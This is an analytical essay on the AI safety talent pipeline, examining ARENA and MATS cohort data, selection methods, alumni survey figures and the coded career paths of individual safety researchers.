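ARENA, the month-long bootcamp, published a report on each of the five cohorts it taught between September 2024 and June 2026.

| Cohort | Applied | Participants | Had or were pursuing a doctorate | Experienced software engineers | Already in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 4 | 10 (over four years) | – |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 11 | 5 (over one year) | 8 |
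| 6.0, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 7 | 6 (over one year) | 1 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 7 | 7 (over one year) | 3 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 (a 27th left early) | 12 | 4 (over one year) | 8 |

Of these 143 people, 41 (29%) had a doctorate or were working towards one, and at least 32 (22%) had more than a year's experience as software engineers. In ARENA's seventh cohort, only seven of the 29 participants had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and the vast majority were in their mid-twenties to early thirties, although ARENA wrote that mid-career software engineers made up a large proportion of the cohort. In its report on the eighth cohort, ARENA described the earlier ones as weighted towards mid-career engineers. That description fits the fourth cohort, where ten people had more than four years' experience at top companies, much better than the three that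 followed.

ARENA also seems to have changed how it counted PhDs. It reports in one place that four members of the fourth cohort (4.0) had a PhD-level qualification or higher, and in another that four had a PhD or were working towards one. The four had probably finished, because ARENA also gives a PhD as the highest degree of 13% of the cohort, which is about four people. If so, the 4.0 count leaves out current doctoral students while all the later counts include them, and part of the jump from four to eleven comes from including them.

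ARENA attributed the jump to selection that favoured people who could show serious engagement with technical safety. That may well be right, but the make-up of cohorts this small also varies by chance. If 29% of suitable candidates are at doctoral level, a random cohort of 28 would usually contain three to thirteen of them, so the fall from eleven in spring 2025 to seven that autumn needs no explanation beyond chance.

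The last column of the table shows that eight of the 28 people in ARENA 5.0 were already alignment researchers, and eight of the 26 in ARENA 8.0 came from safety work or fellowships. ARENA's second group includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another safety programme. Most of these sixteen had probably entered the field before the course began, so their occupation on arrival is not their prior field.

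The occupation lists mix jobs with stages of study, so doctoral students are listed as doctoral students whatever their subject. The reports mention some subjects, including pure mathematics and neuroscience in ARENA's fifth cohort, medical technology and management consulting in its sixth, and epidemiology and particle physics in its eighth. The eighth cohort comes closest to an intake from outside computing, because many of its members were doctoral students and postdocs leaving academia and only one was working as a software engineer. The reports don't count participants by discipline, so these examples show that epidemiologists and physicists get in but not how common they are. A fellowship such as PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), which looks for researchers from the natural and social sciences, presumably has a very different mix.

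Some participants are much younger or older than the typical one. The sixth cohort ranged from an 18-year-old university student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. It included four undergraduates, compared with one in the seventh.

### Degrees at MATS

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. Respondents had finished the programme between several months and about two years earlier, and some may have earned a degree after starting it, so at most 20% had a PhD when they started. The survey counts someone halfway through a doctorate under their bachelor's or master's, so the 20% is not comparable with ARENA's 29%.

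Newer figures on applicants come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of its selection data. It covers everyone who completed an application for the five rounds from summer 2024 (cohort 6.0) to summer 2026 (cohort 10.0). From cohort 6.0 to 9.0, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. The written takeaways underneath mistakenly reverse these trends, describing a growing bachelor's share, a slightly shrinking doctoral share, and applicants who are becoming less formally credentialed.

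The writer may have been looking at the last column, where the doctoral share drops to 8%, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. The levels listed for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% for the other rounds, and according to the method notes, the breakdown omits applicants with no recorded level. If the missing quarter were all doctoral applicants, the true share would be 33% and the earlier rise would have continued. A change in the application form or a mislabelled category is a much more likely cause than a sudden fall in doctoral applicants.

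Even correct applicant figures would not show who became fellows. If 28% of applicants were at doctoral level and they were twice as likely as other applicants to win a place, they would make up 44% of the fellows.

### How selection shapes the intake

The scoring formula MATS used for summer 2026 shows how selection can work against people from other fields. MATS used a language model to grade applicants for empirical research, giving half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution (mainly machine-learning and software engineering, with some mathematics) and 15% to soft skills. Applicants kept their full research score if their experience directly matched the projects they had applied to, but the score was multiplied by 0.85 if their experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. The applicants with the highest totals, about 600 people, went on to the mentors.

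If three applicants each score 8 out of 10 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience keeps a total of 8.0, the one from an adjacent area gets 7.4, and the one from a distant area gets 6.4. A 10 for research would raise the last applicant's total only to 7.0. A low number of biologists among the fellows would therefore be partly a result of the formula, and poor evidence of how many biologists want to enter the field or could do the work. The rule may still be justified, since a twelve-week fellowship leaves little time to learn a new subject.

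Previous research experience has a similar status. In January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, described some tangible research output as, in practice, a requirement for admission to MATS. A later finding that nearly all MATS fellows had done research beforehand would therefore reflect this requirement.

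ARENA applicants take a coding test and then have an interview. ARENA looks for technical aptitude, especially in programming, and for people likely to go into safety rather than general AI development. It advertises through the 80,000 Hours job board, safety Slack channels and its own mailing list to reach people who already know something about the subject. So its participants could already program, had heard of AI safety and leaned towards it. Its intake can't show whether people without those advantages enter the field another way.

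What selectors measure isn't always what the work needs. In an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) examined CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. If someone picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, and this held in three cohorts. Part of the explanation may be statistical. Only admitted people have mentor ratings, and if nearly all of them did well on the test, the remaining differences between them are too small to predict much. Taken together, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. (The overview sums this up as "at most ~25%", which its own middle figure contradicts.)

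Availability also affects who attends. Of the 133 people ARENA selected for its last four cohorts, 26 did not attend the round they were chosen for. Some deferred, and at least one took a job instead. After the 2024 course, participants told ARENA that the short notice had made it hard to arrange five weeks' leave, and the organisers thought they had probably lost talented people as a result. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* makes a similar complaint about the months away that fellowships abroad require. Intake records from residential programmes will therefore underrepresent parents and people with mortgages, and overrepresent students and people between jobs.

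Selection distorts some characteristics less than others. In summer 2026, 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women who applied to MATS met the mentors' standard, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* The uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap widely. Applicants who gave their gender included 2.1 men for each woman, and those who passed included 2.5.

### Job offers and learning at ARENA

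By the last day of ARENA's 2025 spring course, eight participants (29%) had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work. ARENA explains that most of the eight had their offers before they arrived and took the course to do those jobs better, so 29% overstates the course's placement rate. In the summer 2026 cohort, all six confirmed offers predated the course. Six other participants were still in hiring processes, and two of them said their process had come about directly through being at ARENA or in the building where it teaches, which houses several safety organisations. Those two are better evidence of an effect than the six offers, though neither had a job yet.

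ARENA mainly tries to teach skills, and it measures them by asking participants to rate themselves before and after the programme. In the eighth cohort, the average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for testing language models, and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. These increases may understate what participants learned if the programme showed them that their first ratings were too high, or overstate it if enjoying a free month in London led them to rate themselves generously at the end.

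ARENA's organisers tried to check for this by asking participants how accurate their first rating had been. In the seventh cohort, roughly equal numbers thought it had been too high, too low or about right. In the eighth, most thought it had been about right, a sizeable minority thought it had been too low, and two thought it had been too high. These answers give some reassurance that the improvement is real, but they are self-assessments too, and a marked test at the start and end of the course would be more convincing.

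Participants also estimated how long the same material would have taken them alone. The average has stayed between 9 and 11 weeks for all five cohorts. The course takes about five weeks, so by their estimates it saves roughly five weeks. That is a useful but modest effect for someone who would have studied full time anyway. The effect is larger for people who would never have got round to it. One participant told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

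### What the 2024 MATS survey can bear

The 2024 alumni survey covered MATS's first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the respondents, 78% were in alignment work, but 85 of the roughly 157 eligible alumni did not answer, so the share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The range for each separate kind of work is also about 54 percentage points wide.

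| Current work | Respondents | If no non-respondents did this | If all non-respondents did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 (29%) | 13% | 68% |
| Work on AI capabilities | 1 (1.4%) | 0.6% | 55% |

The extremes are unlikely, since they require all 85 non-respondents to have gone the same way. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the overall share would still be a majority, at 57%. The 1.4% share working on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) is much more sensitive to non-response. If just five of the 85 non-respondents were doing such work, the share would be nearly three times as high.

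MATS first published that figure as 7%, then found that two of the five people counted had not finished the programme in time to fall within the survey's scope. Two of the remaining three had answered in September 2024, after the data behind the statistics had been collected. Counting those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

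MATS also published the three people's own job descriptions, which show that the category is blurred. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. A strict reader might count only the first as having left safety. People on labs' safety teams generally ticked the alignment box, and some also ticked capabilities.

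The survey also found that 64% of alumni who got past the first round of interviews for a job and gave details had accepted an offer. This sounds better than it is, because only 54% of the 72 respondents, or about 39 people, had got that far. The 64% therefore represents at most 25 acceptances. That is compatible with 35 people being in alignment jobs or internships, since some had founded their own organisations and others may have had a position before the fellowship.

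### The later figure of about 80%

When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. In another notice for the same round, MATS applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. The figure therefore leaves out recent graduates, many of whom were probably still looking for work. This means that 80% of 446, or 357, is not a reliable count of the alumni working in the field.

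The 80% figure probably came from looking people up. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked how many alumni worked at the large labs, MATS replied that it was separately researching where every alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% comes from that research, survey non-response has little effect on it. In that case, it also suggests that the people who didn't answer the survey weren't very different from those who did.

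The later figure does not quite confirm the earlier 78%, because the categories differ. The survey counted work on alignment and control, while the later figure covers "safety/security", which could include someone who protects a lab's models from theft. More than a third of the 78% were independent researchers. Whether an unemployed alumnus who posts research on a personal website "works directly" in safety depends on who is classifying them, and there is often no public record of grants.

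MATS's more recent figure, 75% of alumni from before 2026, includes another year of graduates. If 2025 graduates were a third of the total and the earlier ones stayed at 80%, about 65% of the 2025 graduates were in the field. That would be reasonable for people who had finished months earlier, and wouldn't necessarily mean that the programme or the job market had got worse. Alternatively, some earlier alumni may have left the field. Reporting each cohort at a fixed interval, such as eighteen months after it finished, would separate these explanations. MATS did something similar on a small scale for its spring 2024 extension, surveying and interviewing 18 fellows about five months after the programme.

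### Checking the 2025 survey against its own numbers

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. With around 446 alumni by then, the response rate would be roughly 28%, well below the previous year's 46%. According to the unsigned analysis of the results, the survey was voluntary and leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The analysis breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort and excludes people from rounds without available application data. Multiplying MATS's percentages by the number of respondents in each cohort gives the counts.

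| Cohorts | Respondents | Published since MATS | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.1 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| 6.0 and 6.1 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | 106 | 68 | 101 | 86 |

The analysis's written takeaways give the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, but the counts in its table give 95%, with no cohort below 83%. A careful reader might trust the table, since people write takeaways from tables.

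But the table can't be right either. If 101 of 106 people work at safety organisations and 86 work at frontier labs, at least 81 must do both. That is possible if a lab's safety team counts as a safety organisation, but it would still mean that 86 MATS alumni worked at frontier labs, when McAleese counted only about 105 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The figures for the newest cohorts are even less believable. Cohort 8.0 ran in summer 2025, so its fellows had barely finished, if at all, when the survey went out, yet 31 of the 33 people from 8.0 and 8.1 supposedly worked at a frontier lab. The most likely explanation is a coding error. According to the method notes, blank answers counted as "no", and if every other answer counted as "yes", the columns would look much like this. Neither the 95% nor the "50–80%+" is safe to quote.

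The publication column is more plausible, and it illustrates censoring. Of the 73 respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 7.1, 56 (77%) had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of 33 (36%) from the two newest cohorts. Papers take months to write and review, so the lower rate among the newest cohorts doesn't show that the quality of fellows fell sharply in 2025.

The takeaways also don't match the responses on how MATS helped. Respondents chose greater research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The takeaways describe connections and résumés as dominant and skills as less common. They may be grouping résumés, connections and references together as ways of becoming known to employers, which respondents chose 75 times in total. But one person could choose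 all three, so the 75 mentions could come from as few as 30 people. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni credited MATS with improving their skills (49%) than with giving them credentials that employers would recognise (38%).

### Where alumni would have been otherwise

Even a perfect record of where alumni work wouldn't show how many of them are there because of the programme. MATS asked about its effect in 2024, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. (This is a different 78% from the share in alignment work.) The combined figure doesn't show how many answered "probably", and "possibly" can mean a slim chance. Only 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months.

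Some answers carry more weight because the person can point to a specific mechanism. One respondent wrote that the skills and workshop paper from the fellowship "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". Another was certain that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS, and a founder who met the necessary people at the fellowship is in a good position to know that. Other alumni described drawbacks. A machine-learning engineer thought that staying in their old job would have made them a better engineer, and one person came away feeling that they had no place in the field, which slowed their involvement. Respondents were evidently willing to criticise the programme, but the most discouraged alumni were probably the least likely to answer.

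In the same survey, 30% said they would have done the programme without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into safety research. But willingness to work unpaid wouldn't by itself have got them a mentor, and respondents rated mentors and fellow participants as the most valuable parts of the programme.

Mentors' assessments are one alternative to self-report. MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of 56 fellows from winter 2023–24 could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team. These are opinions about potential, and mentors have an interest in the success of people they chose. In later cohorts, a single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in mentors' scores for supposedly separate qualities. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of someone scores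 them higher on everything.

A funder would learn much more from a comparison group. MATS already has one, because in summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Both groups had reached the final stage, and since applications predict performance so weakly, the people near the line probably differed little in ability. After eighteen months, staff could look up everyone's public profile, which is how Chris Clay compiled a dataset of 647 fellows from several programmes. If 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were in safety work, the gap of 15 percentage points would be a fair first estimate of an offer's effect. Its margin of error would be about 14 points, so MATS would need several rounds to measure the effect well. Comparing the dates of people's first safety posts would also show whether the fellowship mainly speeds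 up careers that would have happened anyway.

Some people on the waiting list would get in later or apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. The analysts would have to keep such people in the waiting-list group, because dropping them would remove its most persistent members and make the fellowship look more effective than it was. The estimate would also apply only to people near the admissions cutoff. It could help a funder decide whether to pay for twenty more places, but it wouldn't show how much the strongest fellows gained, which might be much less or much more.

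None of these records include information from employers. If a lab hires a MATS alumnus for a post that it would otherwise have given to an equally good candidate, the alumnus's career has changed without any increase in the amount of safety research. Finding out how often that happens would mean asking hiring managers who their second choice was and whether they would have made that person an offer.

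## Reconstructing how individuals reached their first safety post

A programme's records begin when somebody applies and usually stop soon after they leave. Interviews and biographies can cover the years before and after, including jobs in other industries and abandoned degrees. But people tell their stories in different orders and leave out different things, so someone has to extract the same facts from each account before comparing them.

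### Coding an account

These seven items are enough to make most accounts comparable.

1. Date of entry, marked as provisional if only part of the work concerned safety.
2. Prior field.
3. Highest degree completed by entry, with any unfinished degree noted separately.
4. First contact: the earliest encounter with the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous.
5. Programmes attended before or at entry, and whether they paid.
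6. Interruptions of study, and whether each came before, at or after entry.
7. The source of each fact: who wrote it, and how long after the event.

A missing fact should be recorded as "not stated", never as "none". If two sources disagree about a date, a record made at the time by whoever funded the person is better than the person's memory, which is better than someone else's summary. For motives, the person's own account comes first, since a funder can't know why someone applied.

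People can encounter AI safety well before they enter the field. One independent researcher took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019 but didn't start looking for funding until about June 2020.

First safety posts are hardest to date for people who took doctorates. Quintin Pope was already interested in alignment when he enrolled at Oregon State in 2019, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His interest doesn't show that he had funding to work on alignment, so his enrolment gives only the earliest likely date of entry. Other people enter the field before starting a doctorate. According to the university profile *Matthew Farrugia Roberts*, he started his at Oxford in 2024, after an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and research jobs at two other safety groups. Dating his entry to 2024 would miss all of that earlier work.

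A second person should code at least some of the accounts independently. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022 and recorded each person's area of AI twice, once from the interview and once from their website and Google Scholar page. The two versions did not match closely.

### Estimating age from a degree

Few biographies give a date of birth, but many give the year of a degree. Gates estimated each interviewee's age by counting the years since their first degree and adding 22. Someone who graduated in 2014 therefore came out as 30 in 2022, which was also the median. The estimates ran from 19, for a student three years short of graduating, to 56. The same method gives an age at entry:

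age at entry ≈ year of entry − year of first degree + 22

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, provides a test of estimating age from graduation date. He worked as a data scientist for five years after university and left in late 2018, so he graduated in about 2013. Assuming he graduated at 22, he would have been 28 when he received his first grant in late 2019. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth gave his age as 29, so he was about 27 when the grant arrived. A one-year error matters little when distinguishing people in their twenties from people in their thirties, but it is too large to determine whether one group entered at 24 and another at 25.

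A graduation age of 22 fits the usual American pattern of starting a four-year degree at 18, but only 27 of Gates's 97 interviewees took their first degree in the United States. English students often finish at 21, while students in countries with longer degrees or military service may finish at 24 or later.

The method gives badly wrong ages for people who went to university late. Someone who graduated at 35 and entered the field two years later would be recorded as 24 instead of 37. The estimate can also be too low when a profile lists only a later degree, because a coder may mistake a master's for the first degree. The formula can't be used for people who left university without graduating, but age can sometimes be estimated from the year a person started. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, began university in 2015 and received his first safety grant in 2022. If he started at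 18 or 19, he was about 25 or 26 when he received the grant.

### Eleven interviews from 2022

In 2022 an interviewer at Nonlinear, a nonprofit, published short descriptions of how eleven people entered AI safety. Several had spent time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit once called the Singularity Institute, or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. The table presents the descriptions in coded form, with corrections where the person, an employer or a funder has published a better account.

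| Person | Prior field | First contact | First funded safety work | Doctoral study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Data science | At university | Grant, November 2019 | Never started |
| Alex Turner | AI doctorate, working on molecules | *Superintelligence*, 2017 | CHAI internship, summer 2018 | Changed topic and supervisor |
| Vael Gates | Neuroscience doctorate | Through CHAI | Uncertain; perhaps a postdoctoral post | Completed |
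| Justin Shovelain | Doctorate, subject not stated | Online reading, about 2003 | Singularity Institute fellowship, undated | Left at entry |
| William Saunders | Machine learning at Google | Not stated | FHI internship, undated | Started after entry, then left |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Machine learning at IBM | Not stated | FHI scholars programme, provisional | Started two years after entry |
| Dan Hendrycks | Computer science | Not stated | During doctorate, undated | Enrolled in 2022 |
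| Ethan Perez | Machine learning doctorate | Not stated | During doctorate, undated | Enrolled in 2022 |
| Stephen Casper | Statistics and machine learning, after biology | *Superintelligence* | CHAI internship, undated | Started after entry |
| Scott Emmons | Mathematics and computer science | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | Probably the doctorate, undated | Enrolled in 2022 |
| Ramana Kumar | Formal verification (proving software correct) | LessWrong, from 2008 | Research grant, undated | Enrolled at first contact |

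(*Superintelligence* is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people.)

All eleven had studied a science or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three came to safety from jobs outside academia and eight straight from university study. Nearly all had a background in computing or mathematics by the time they entered, but Gates had trained in psychology and neuroscience. Gates also asked not to be counted as a safety researcher, which leaves ten. The interviewer warned that the sample was not random. Everyone in it was at least familiar with the effective altruism movement or the rationality community around LessWrong, and most were active in one or the other.

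The interviewer reported that three of the eleven had dropped out of doctorates, but the individual descriptions identify only two of them, Shovelain and Saunders. Shovelain stopped his doctorate after joining the Singularity Institute's fellowship. Saunders was already in the field when he began the doctorate he later left, having done MIRI's summer programme and the internship at FHI. The interviewer also repeated a joke that dropping out is the real qualification for the field, which fits at most one of the two.

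Two public profiles of Saunders omit his unfinished doctorate and the early programmes, so counts of interruptions based on such biographies will be too low. METR's *William Saunders* lists a master's degree and work at Google, the research company Ought and OpenAI. The Alignment Forum's *William Saunders* lists only OpenAI, from 2021 to 2024. A coder who saw only the forum profile would date his entry to 2021, several jobs after it happened.

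Dates are the weakest part of the interviews. The descriptions are enough to infer a year of entry for only two people, Wentworth and Turner, and the year for Wentworth is wrong. Hendrycks, Perez and Emmons may have no exact entry date, because they were doctoral students whose research was, or became, relevant to safety, and no new employer or grant marked the change. A coder could record a range for them, from the start of the doctorate to the first safety paper.

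### Wentworth, Turner and Bajgar

Wentworth knew about AI safety at university but was not especially focused on it. As a data scientist he became interested in the theory of agency, the study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. According to the interview description, he quit his start-up job in 2018, attended MIRI's summer fellowship the same year and won a grant that autumn. But by his own account, he left the job in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and received his first grant in late 2019.

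The funder's records support Wentworth's account. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks, listed $30,000 for his work on a theory of abstraction, with a payout date of 22 November 2019. The interview description therefore leaves out about a year when he had no safety funding and had not settled on alignment. This omission matters to anyone planning a similar move, because they may have to fund such a year themselves.

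Wentworth had no postgraduate degree, though he describes his undergraduate courses as close to a doctoral programme. He had also been writing on LessWrong and working on agency before he quit. He says a grant application takes about a day, but a newcomer should expect to read, work out a research strategy and publish some posts first. He guesses that someone with his 2018 knowledge who knew from the start what they wanted would need a few months.

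Turner took up AI safety during his doctorate. In January 2018 he was in his second year, working on molecules, and had just finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He saw an advertisement for a summer internship at CHAI that asked for a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. At that point he had accepted the importance of the problem only weeks earlier and had read no results in the field, according to *Swimming Upstream* (2018), his account from that spring. He applied mainly to find out what he needed to learn. He read a 29-page paper on safety problems, had an idea for one of them within twenty minutes, and then ran experiments to try to prove himself wrong.

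CHAI accepted Turner, but his supervisor disagreed with him about preparing for more advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a change of topic. Leaving the lab meant giving up a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer, and Turner thought he might have to end his studies or go into debt. He asked friends, the university's confidential advisers and safety researchers elsewhere for advice. He also imagined that a year had passed and the move had failed, to work out what could go wrong. He then found a new supervisor.

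The procedure dates Turner's entry to summer 2018, when the internship began. He started his doctorate in autumn 2016, so he was about 24 at entry if he had graduated that year. His record shows no interruption of study, although he came close to one, and a CV would show a single six-year doctorate at the same university.

Bajgar's route was longer. As a mathematics student, he read a popular online article about AI and became convinced that the technology would matter enormously. He taught himself machine learning and got a job at IBM Watson, working on software that understands text. He started to worry about safety only later, when he attended large AI conferences for work and found the field moving fast with little attention to long-term effects. He therefore came to see AI as important well before he had any recorded concern about its dangers. A researcher coding his history who treated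 these as one step would make his path look much more direct than it was.

Bajgar moved from IBM to FHI's research scholars programme, and two years later he began a doctorate at Oxford. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* confirms the doctoral place, with funding from a British research council and DeepMind. Joining the programme doesn't prove that he had entered AI safety, because scholars could work on other subjects. One of his contemporaries, for example, was helping to lead FHI's biotechnology team. If Bajgar worked mainly on AI safety while in the programme, he entered the field before his doctorate; otherwise, he entered it during the doctorate or later. The descriptions give neither the year he joined the programme nor the year of his first degree, so his age at entry can't be estimated.

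### Eight accounts chosen by a funder

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, includes nine newer accounts. The grantmaker asked people how they had come to their present work and what had influenced them most. The account from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is a long passage in his own words. Each of the other eight is a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, followed by quotations from the person.

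| Person | First funded safety work | Interruption of study | Present work | Researcher now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau | Redwood Research, teaching and then an internship | A semester off for the internship | Grantmaking | No |
| Rachel Weinberg | Unclear; she organised events | A semester off to study AI safety | AI Futures Project, after running a conference | No |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Personal grant, 2022 | Paused doctorate | Chief executive of Apollo Research | Leads researchers |
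| Adam Kaufman | MATS placement at Redwood | Time off university to stay at Redwood | Technical staff at Redwood | Yes |
| Gabriel Wu | Unclear | None mentioned | Alignment work at OpenAI | Yes |
| Catherine Brewer | Summer fellowship, probably ERA | None mentioned | Grantmaking | No |
| Aric Floyd | Unclear | None mentioned | Presenting videos | No |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS research phase | None mentioned | Director of MATS | No |

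Only Kaufman and Wu are clearly researchers now, though a third person runs a research organisation and could be counted. Nadeau, Brewer and Kidd did research or held research placements before moving to other work. The eight accounts are therefore better evidence of how people enter the wider field than of how researchers enter it.

Half of the eight interrupted their studies, but three of those four had an offer of money or a research place first. Nadeau took his semester off because Redwood had offered him an internship. Kaufman had already worked at Redwood through MATS when he took time off to stay. Hobbhahn had a grant for part-time research before he paused his doctorate. Only Weinberg took time off to explore the subject, and she decided that research did not interest her. Shovelain, in the earlier interviews, also had a place at the Singularity Institute before he gave up his doctorate.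 These cases are therefore weak evidence that leaving university is a good way into AI safety.

The rate means little, since the grantmaker admits to cherry-picking these people, partly because their work already looked impactful. The grantmaker, whose team funds many programmes that recruit and train people, argues in the post that such programmes are more valuable than most readers think. Nadeau and Brewer work for Coefficient Giving. Kidd runs MATS, Floyd works for 80,000 Hours and Weinberg founded a conference called The Curve, all of which have received money from the same team. Their accounts may be honest, but people whose lives a programme had changed were more useful to the argument than people who had found a job without one.

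The accounts also overlap. Nadeau and Weinberg went to the same small series of workshops in 2022, and Floyd and Kidd both attended another workshop that year. Kaufman and Wu belonged to the same student group at Harvard, where Nadeau also met people working on AI safety. Nadeau learned practical machine learning from Stephen Casper, one of the eleven people in the earlier interviews, and Wentworth was Kidd's mentor at MATS. The two sets together include 19 people, but many of them moved in the same circles, so they provide much less independent evidence than 19 strangers would.

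The AI-written summaries introduce further gaps. Wu's summary records that he applied for an internship at Redwood, but not whether he got it. It then mentions work with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, without a date or any mention of pay, so a reader can't determine his point of entry into the field. Only two of the eight summaries mention what the person studied. Hobbhahn studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and Kidd was doing a physics doctorate. The grantmaker had asked about influences, so people had little reason to mention their degrees. A coder can treat the quotations as the person's own testimony, but the summaries are second-hand and need checking against a CV.

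### Six people at Oxford

Accounts that people publish for other reasons avoid some of this selection. The first three of the six below cover everyone in the 2025 intake of one Oxford doctoral centre whose profile lists AI safety, AI governance or the interpretability of AI systems as a research interest. The other three cover people with an Oxford connection, one each from physics, philosophy and neuroscience. These three were chosen for their disciplines, so they show that such paths exist but not how common they are.

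AIMS CDT's *Our Students* has profiles of twelve students in the 2025 intake, and three meet the first condition. (A fourth, who works on the formal verification of AI-based systems, would qualify under a broader definition of safety.)

- Tom Bush took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics in 2023, became interested in AI during the pandemic lockdowns, and completed a master's in machine learning in 2024.
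- Evžen Wybitul studied bioinformatics and then data science, and took part in MATS twice.
- Avi Semler studied mathematics and computer science, followed by a master's in mathematical sciences, and became interested in safety as AI systems rapidly improved.

Bush's profile at the centre mentions a year of interpretability research but no employer. His personal website, *Thomas Bush*, lists a place at MATS and a research assistant's post at the Krueger AI Safety Lab. He therefore probably entered the field between mid-2024 and mid-2025, before his doctorate, at an estimated age of 23 or 24. He may have been a year younger, since he took his first degree in England. His prior field is machine learning, although a reader might find his earlier switch from politics and economics more interesting. Recording the first degree as well would capture changes like this.

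If Wybitul's first MATS placement carried a stipend, Wybitul entered the field then, but the profile doesn't give the placement's date. The first funded work listed for Semler is the doctorate. Its main subject may not be settled yet, so 2025 is a provisional entry date.

The physicist is James Fox, whose university profile, *James Fox*, lists a Cambridge degree, two summers at CERN, work for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several start-ups, and then a doctorate motivated by building safe AI systems. The profile doesn't date the earlier jobs, and the centre studies many threats besides AI, so his entry could have come before the doctorate or during it. The entry of the philosopher, Elliott Thornley, is much easier to date. His CV at the University of Oxford shows a doctorate from 2019 to 2022 and a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit,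 in 2023. However, the year of his first degree is missing, so the age formula can't be used.

Kai Sandbrink was a doctoral student in computational cognitive neuroscience when he wrote a research statement, *Kai Sandbrink*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The statement describes research interests relevant to AI safety, such as helping AI systems estimate their own uncertainty, and an affiliation with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance. It doesn't show whether anyone was paying him to work mainly on safety, so we can't tell from it whether he had entered the field.

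### What hindsight does to these stories

People describing their careers already know the outcome, so they tend to remember the steps that led to their present job and forget the ones that didn't. Wentworth was open about his year without funding, but the interview description presents his resignation, a summer programme and the grant as one continuous sequence.

Later accounts can also change the order of events. According to the interview description, Turner studied a great deal of mathematics, got to know safety researchers and then applied to CHAI. In his 2018 account, he applied almost immediately, worried about his mathematics and expecting to fail. He may have started studying in the few weeks before he applied. Still, a newcomer who read only the later version would think that long preparation had to come first, while one who read the 2018 account might apply straight away.

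Accounts written at the time can also be unreliable. Turner finished *Swimming Upstream* after CHAI had accepted him and he had found a new supervisor, and he might not have written it if either had turned him down. He credited nearly every change to deliberate use of the Sequences, and said he had not fitted those references to the story afterwards. But after finishing his doctorate, he thought that in 2018 he had been seeing his life as the story of an upstart researcher. He stopped seeing it that way when he injured his hands and could no longer type.

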